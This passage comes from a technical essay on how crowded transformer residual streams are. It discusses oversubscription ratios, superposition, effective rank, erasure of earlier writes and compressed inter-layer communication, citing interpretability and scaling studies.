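| 0.5 | 192 | 3,072 |
| 1 | 768 | 12,288 |

GPT-3 has eight times the oversubscription ratio of GPT-2 small, but its residual stream is 16 times as wide, so it can carry 16 times as many active signals at any given noise level.

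Trained models can break each assumption in this estimate. Signals differ in size, and a signal 77 times as large as the others would be read with noise of only 0.1 even if everything in GPT-2 small were active. Training can also produce reading directions that avoid the strongest sources of interference. But signals that usually occur together may add up instead of cancelling, so the noise can exceed the estimate.

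### What sparse activation changes

The noise depends on how many signals are active, so having many writers does little harm if most are inactive at any moment. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features and then rebuild it. One network had 20 features and five dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five of them in overlapping directions.

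The network could recover more signals than it had dimensions because it applied ReLU after its linear read. In a minimal example from Shi and colleagues, two signals share one dimension. Each signal is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, and the stored number is the first minus the second. ReLU of that number returns the first signal, and ReLU of its negative returns the second. These reads are wrong only when both signals are active, which happens once in 10,000 cases. The ReLU reads capture 99% of each signal's variance, while the best linear read captures 50%.

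An MLP neuron also applies a nonlinear function to a linear read, so it can filter out weak interference in the same way. An attention head's value vector is a linear read with no nonlinearity, so it passes the interference on.

In theory, too, the width needed depends more on the number of active signals than on the total number. Shi and colleagues report that a fixed linear map needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active signals, while a decoder that searches for a sparse solution needs a width roughly proportional to that number. Both requirements grow only logarithmically with the total number of signals. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its width, so thousands of writing directions are not a problem in themselves.

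Individual neurons are probably not silent often enough to lower the noise estimate to a workable level. If 5.2% of GPT-2 small's neurons were active, as in the ReLU model measured earlier, about 1,900 neurons would write at once, along with the heads' 9,216 dimensions, which write on every token. The estimated noise would still be 3.8 times the signal. A model could hardly work with that much noise on every read. Because GPT-2 small does work, its signals must be unequal in size, overlap in content, or include many that later layers do not need.

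### Do heads and neurons carry separate signals?

The outputs of attention heads overlap considerably. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million vectors from each of several points in language models and calculated their effective rank, which measures how evenly the vectors spread over the available dimensions. The calculation divides the singular values, which measure the spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions, by their sum and exponentiates the entropy of the resulting shares. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

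They also tested how many dimensions the model needs. They removed an output completely, then put its components back, strongest first, until the model had regained 99% of the lost performance. The last column gives results for the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Vectors | Effective rank, share of d_model | Dimensions needed for 99% of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | about 60% | 39.1% |
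| MLP output | about 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% |

The pattern was similar in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Wang and colleagues trace much of it to the output matrix, which compresses the heads' combined results into fewer dimensions. Counting only 60% of the head output width would lower Llama 3 8B's oversubscription ratio from 144 to about 131. The correction is small because neurons account for most of the ratio.

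The same measurement reveals much less about neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, 14,336 neurons per layer write into 4,096 dimensions, so the rank of their output cannot exceed 4,096 however many separate signals they carry. An effective rank near 90% shows that the MLP layer uses almost the whole width, but the figure would be much the same for 4,000 signals or 14,000. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) found a similar pattern in the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The MLP matrices that write to the stream had a high effective rank throughout training in all but the smallest model.

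Comparing what each neuron reads with what it writes is more informative. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) calculated the cosine between each neuron's up direction and writing direction in 12 models with gated MLPs. A cosine near 1 means the neuron adds more of what it has just detected, which they call enrichment. In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in the earlier layers, and enrichment neurons were more common there than neurons that remove what they detect. An enrichment neuron raises the oversubscription ratio as much as any other neuron, but it mostly strengthens an existing signal.

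One neuron can also carry parts of several signals. In a toy network that Shi and colleagues review, 50 neurons learned to compute 100 functions. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. Counting neurons would give half the actual number of signals in that network, but too many in a layer full of enrichment neurons.

### How much of the stream is in use

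The effective rank of about 90% shows that the residual stream is not mostly empty, but it doesn't establish that the stream is crowded, because 4,096 signals with one dimension each would fill Llama 3.1 8B's stream as evenly as 400,000 overlapping ones.

More writers do not necessarily spread the stream over more dimensions either. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the stream's effective rank before and after each attention and MLP layer in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from three multiple-choice tests. At what it calls the bottleneck layer, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average and the MLP lowered it by 6.6%. Attention raised it and the MLP lowered it in both models and on all three tests. MLP layers contain most of the writers and their outputs have high effective rank, but if those outputs mainly strengthen directions that are already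 strong, adding them makes the stream more concentrated.

Different measures of rank can give very different values for the same matrix. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that queries, keys and values in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters have a low stable rank in every layer. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so one strong direction can dominate it. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of about 2 and an effective rank of about 88. A low stable rank therefore does not rule out many weaker signals in what the heads read.

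Using principal component analysis, Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings seem to leave much of the residual stream free for the layers. When they analysed embeddings and unembeddings together, they found some dimensions that both used and others that only one used.

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) measured the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in dozens of models and found two groups of models. In one group, mostly narrower models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the average cosine was typically between 0.1 and 0.9, which means the embeddings share a large common component. In the other group, the cosines clustered around zero, and the mean plus two standard deviations was mostly 0.09 or less.

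Guha interprets the second pattern as tight packing of nearly orthogonal directions. But if the mean is close to zero, a value of 0.09 implies a standard deviation of 0.045, which is what random vectors would have in about 500 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions it would be only 0.016. The wider spread is consistent with the embeddings occupying only part of the stream.

### Erasing earlier writes

If layers remove signals that are no longer needed, the stream holds fewer signals at once than the ratio suggests. Elhage and colleagues suspected from the weights that some neurons and attention heads do this. The neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read. The heads attend mainly to the current token, and their combined value and output matrices write back the negative of part of what the heads read.

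A transformer can erase stored values. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a theoretical study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, constructs weights that reset these values to zero so that leftovers from one pass don't disturb the next.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) provide the best direct evidence in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer GPT-2-style model with a width of 512, and tracked how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the residual stream on 300 random samples of the model's training text. Nearly all of the output remained before the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 91% of it.

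To check the cause, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the streams that the six heads use to compute their values. With this change, 91% of the first head's output remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in the normal run. The six heads therefore respond to what the first head writes, rather than writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

They studied only one head in one small model, though, and it is unclear whether erasing its output freed any useful space. The head's apparent effect on certain predictions barely changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text. Part of its output may therefore have been nearly constant, in which case removing that part would not have made room for information.

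In larger models, the evidence comes from weights alone. Gerstner and Schütze found that the median cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights turns negative in the last layers of all 12 models. This could be memory management, but Elhage and colleagues had already noted that such neurons might instead delete information only under certain conditions, as part of a computation.

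Gated neurons can work this way. In what Gerstner and Schütze call conditional depletion, the up direction is opposite to the writing direction and the gate direction is perpendicular to both. Such a neuron might remove the prediction "review" only when the model is predicting a verb. This changes the prediction and need not be related to a shortage of space. If the gate reading is slightly negative, the Swish function returns a negative number, and the same neuron strengthens the signal instead.

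Their threshold for depletion is also permissive, at a cosine of −0.5. A neuron exactly at that threshold adds about 1.7 units in other directions for every unit it removes. It could be useful in the computation, but it would be a poor way to clear space.

The oversubscription ratio counts not only the erased writes but also the heads and neurons that erase them.

### Older writes fade as the stream grows

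Earlier writes can also lose influence without being erased. In GPT-2 XL, the stream vector's length grows about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold. Attention and MLP outputs grow at about the same rate for much of the network. Every layer normalises its input, so a write that stays the same size makes up a shrinking share of what later layers read. At this rate, its share halves about every 16 layers.

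Suppose the writes grow in size by 4.5% per layer through all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. For a signal from the last layer, all the other writes then cause about as much noise as 11.7 layers of equal strength would. That amounts to about 58 widths of writing instead of 240, which lowers the estimated noise from 15.5 to 7.6 times the signal. A signal from the first layer is about an eighth as large as one from the last, so the noise is about 60 times its size.

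Normalisation may explain the growth. It removes the stream's actual length from a layer's input, which makes it hard for the layer to cancel an old write exactly, so writing new information more strongly may be easier. This is a guess, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the stream gets shorter.

Late layers' own influence fades if they do not write more strongly as the stream grows. In GPT-2 XL, the attention output seems to stop keeping pace with that growth after about layer 30. Zhu and colleagues designed hyper-connections partly because deep layers in ordinary transformers tend to contribute little. The oversubscription ratio does not measure either kind of fading.

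### How little can pass between layers

Luo and colleagues point out that layer 30 of an ordinary transformer cannot read layer 3's output separately, because the residual stream keeps only the sum of the earlier outputs. Any information layer 30 needs from layer 3 must remain recoverable after the layers in between add their own outputs. Ordinary transformers perform well anyway, so later layers evidently do not need separate access to every earlier output.

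*ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) tested how little a model can pass from one layer to the next. The goal was to train models on computers connected by slow internet links, with each layer on a different machine. The model has about 2 billion parameters and eight layers of width 4,096. After every layer except the last, a small network compresses each token's stream to 32 numbers, and another expands it back to 4,096. A direct path also preserves 32 of the stream's coordinates from layer to layer.

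After training on 26 billion tokens, the compressed model had a perplexity of 21.77, compared with 21.75 for an ordinary model. With 40 numbers instead of 32, the compressed model's perplexity was 21.60. If the layers have Llama 3 8B's proportions, the ordinary model's oversubscription ratio is 36. Dividing the same number of writers by 32 instead of 4,096 gives a ratio of about 4,600.

The comparison favours the compressed model, however, because Aboudib and colleagues trained it with Muon and the ordinary model with the more common AdamW, even though they found that Muon also trains ordinary models faster. In a shorter, fairer test of 12 hours with AdamW for both, the loss was 4.05 for the compressed model and 3.86 for the ordinary one, so the compressed model's perplexity was about 21% higher. The gap might close with more training, since the ordinary model also learned faster at first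 in the long runs, but compression clearly raised the loss early on.

Thirty-two numbers can also carry a lot of information, since they have 10^64 possible combinations if each has 100 distinguishable values. The compressing and expanding networks are nonlinear, so they can encode information in ways that a linear read could not decode. Within each layer, attention and the MLP still work at the full width. The experiment therefore suggests that the amount of information passing between layers can be small, but not that layers could read it directly from a stream of width 32.

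This helps reconcile the result with the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which needed 96.9% of the stream's dimensions. Llama learned to use the width it had, so cutting dimensions after training disrupts what it learned. The compressed model was trained from the start with only 32 numbers passing between layers.

### Width and loss

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that wider language models have lower loss partly because their overlapping features interfere less. They trained toy models to compress up to 10,240 features and rebuild them with ReLU, and adjusted the training to control how many features the models stored. When the models stored nearly all the features in overlapping directions, loss was inversely proportional to width for a wide range of feature frequencies. Loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features,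 so it scaled roughly as k/d, the square of the noise estimate above.

They then examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature and its vector in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly inversely proportional to width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. At that rate, doubling the width reduces this part of the loss by about 47%.

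These results fit the theory well, but they do not isolate the effect of width, because wider models in these families usually also have more layers and parameters. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the unembedding matrix, so they did not observe interference between layers. Shi and colleagues accept the match between the toy models and the real ones but say the mechanism behind it has yet to be established.

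Even if the explanation is right, the oversubscription ratio does not measure harm. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, the ratio rises from 60 to 240 while loss falls, because the larger model is deeper and wider. In the toy models, storing more features in overlapping directions also lowered loss at the same width. Some interference can be worth accepting when the alternative is to drop features.

The compressed model of Aboudib and colleagues is consistent with this account. Its unembedding still reads a stream of width 4,096, and the unembedding is where Liu and colleagues measured overlaps. A model may need a large width to compute and to separate possible next tokens, but a much smaller one to carry information from one layer to the next.

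### Measuring the effect of the ratio itself

Wang and colleagues measured effective dimension, Janiak and colleagues measured erasure, and Liu and colleagues measured overlap. None of them tested whether models with higher oversubscription ratios have more interference or are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues discuss a similar number, the ratio of features to dimensions, and conclude that it does not by itself determine whether the features can be recovered. The oversubscription ratio is an even weaker guide because its calculation does not include the number of features.

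Some evidence suggests that sharing the stream makes interpretation harder. Direct logit attribution, a common method, estimates a component's effect on the next-token scores by applying the unembedding matrix to its output. In GELU-4L, it credited the first-layer head with effects that later heads largely cancelled. The head's estimated effects had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the heads that erase its output. With conventional layers, GELU-4L has an oversubscription ratio of only 20, so this problem can arise at ratios far below those of large models.

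Neurons that respond to several unrelated features don't prove crowding either. Shi and colleagues describe networks that had enough room to give every feature its own dimension but still developed such neurons because of their random initial weights and the training method.

Researchers could test this directly by training models with the same width and depth but different MLP expansion ratios, then measuring how much of each read comes from unwanted signals. But it is hard to decide which signals are unwanted in a trained language model because its features are unknown, whereas in a toy model the researcher chooses the features and knows the correct value of each one.
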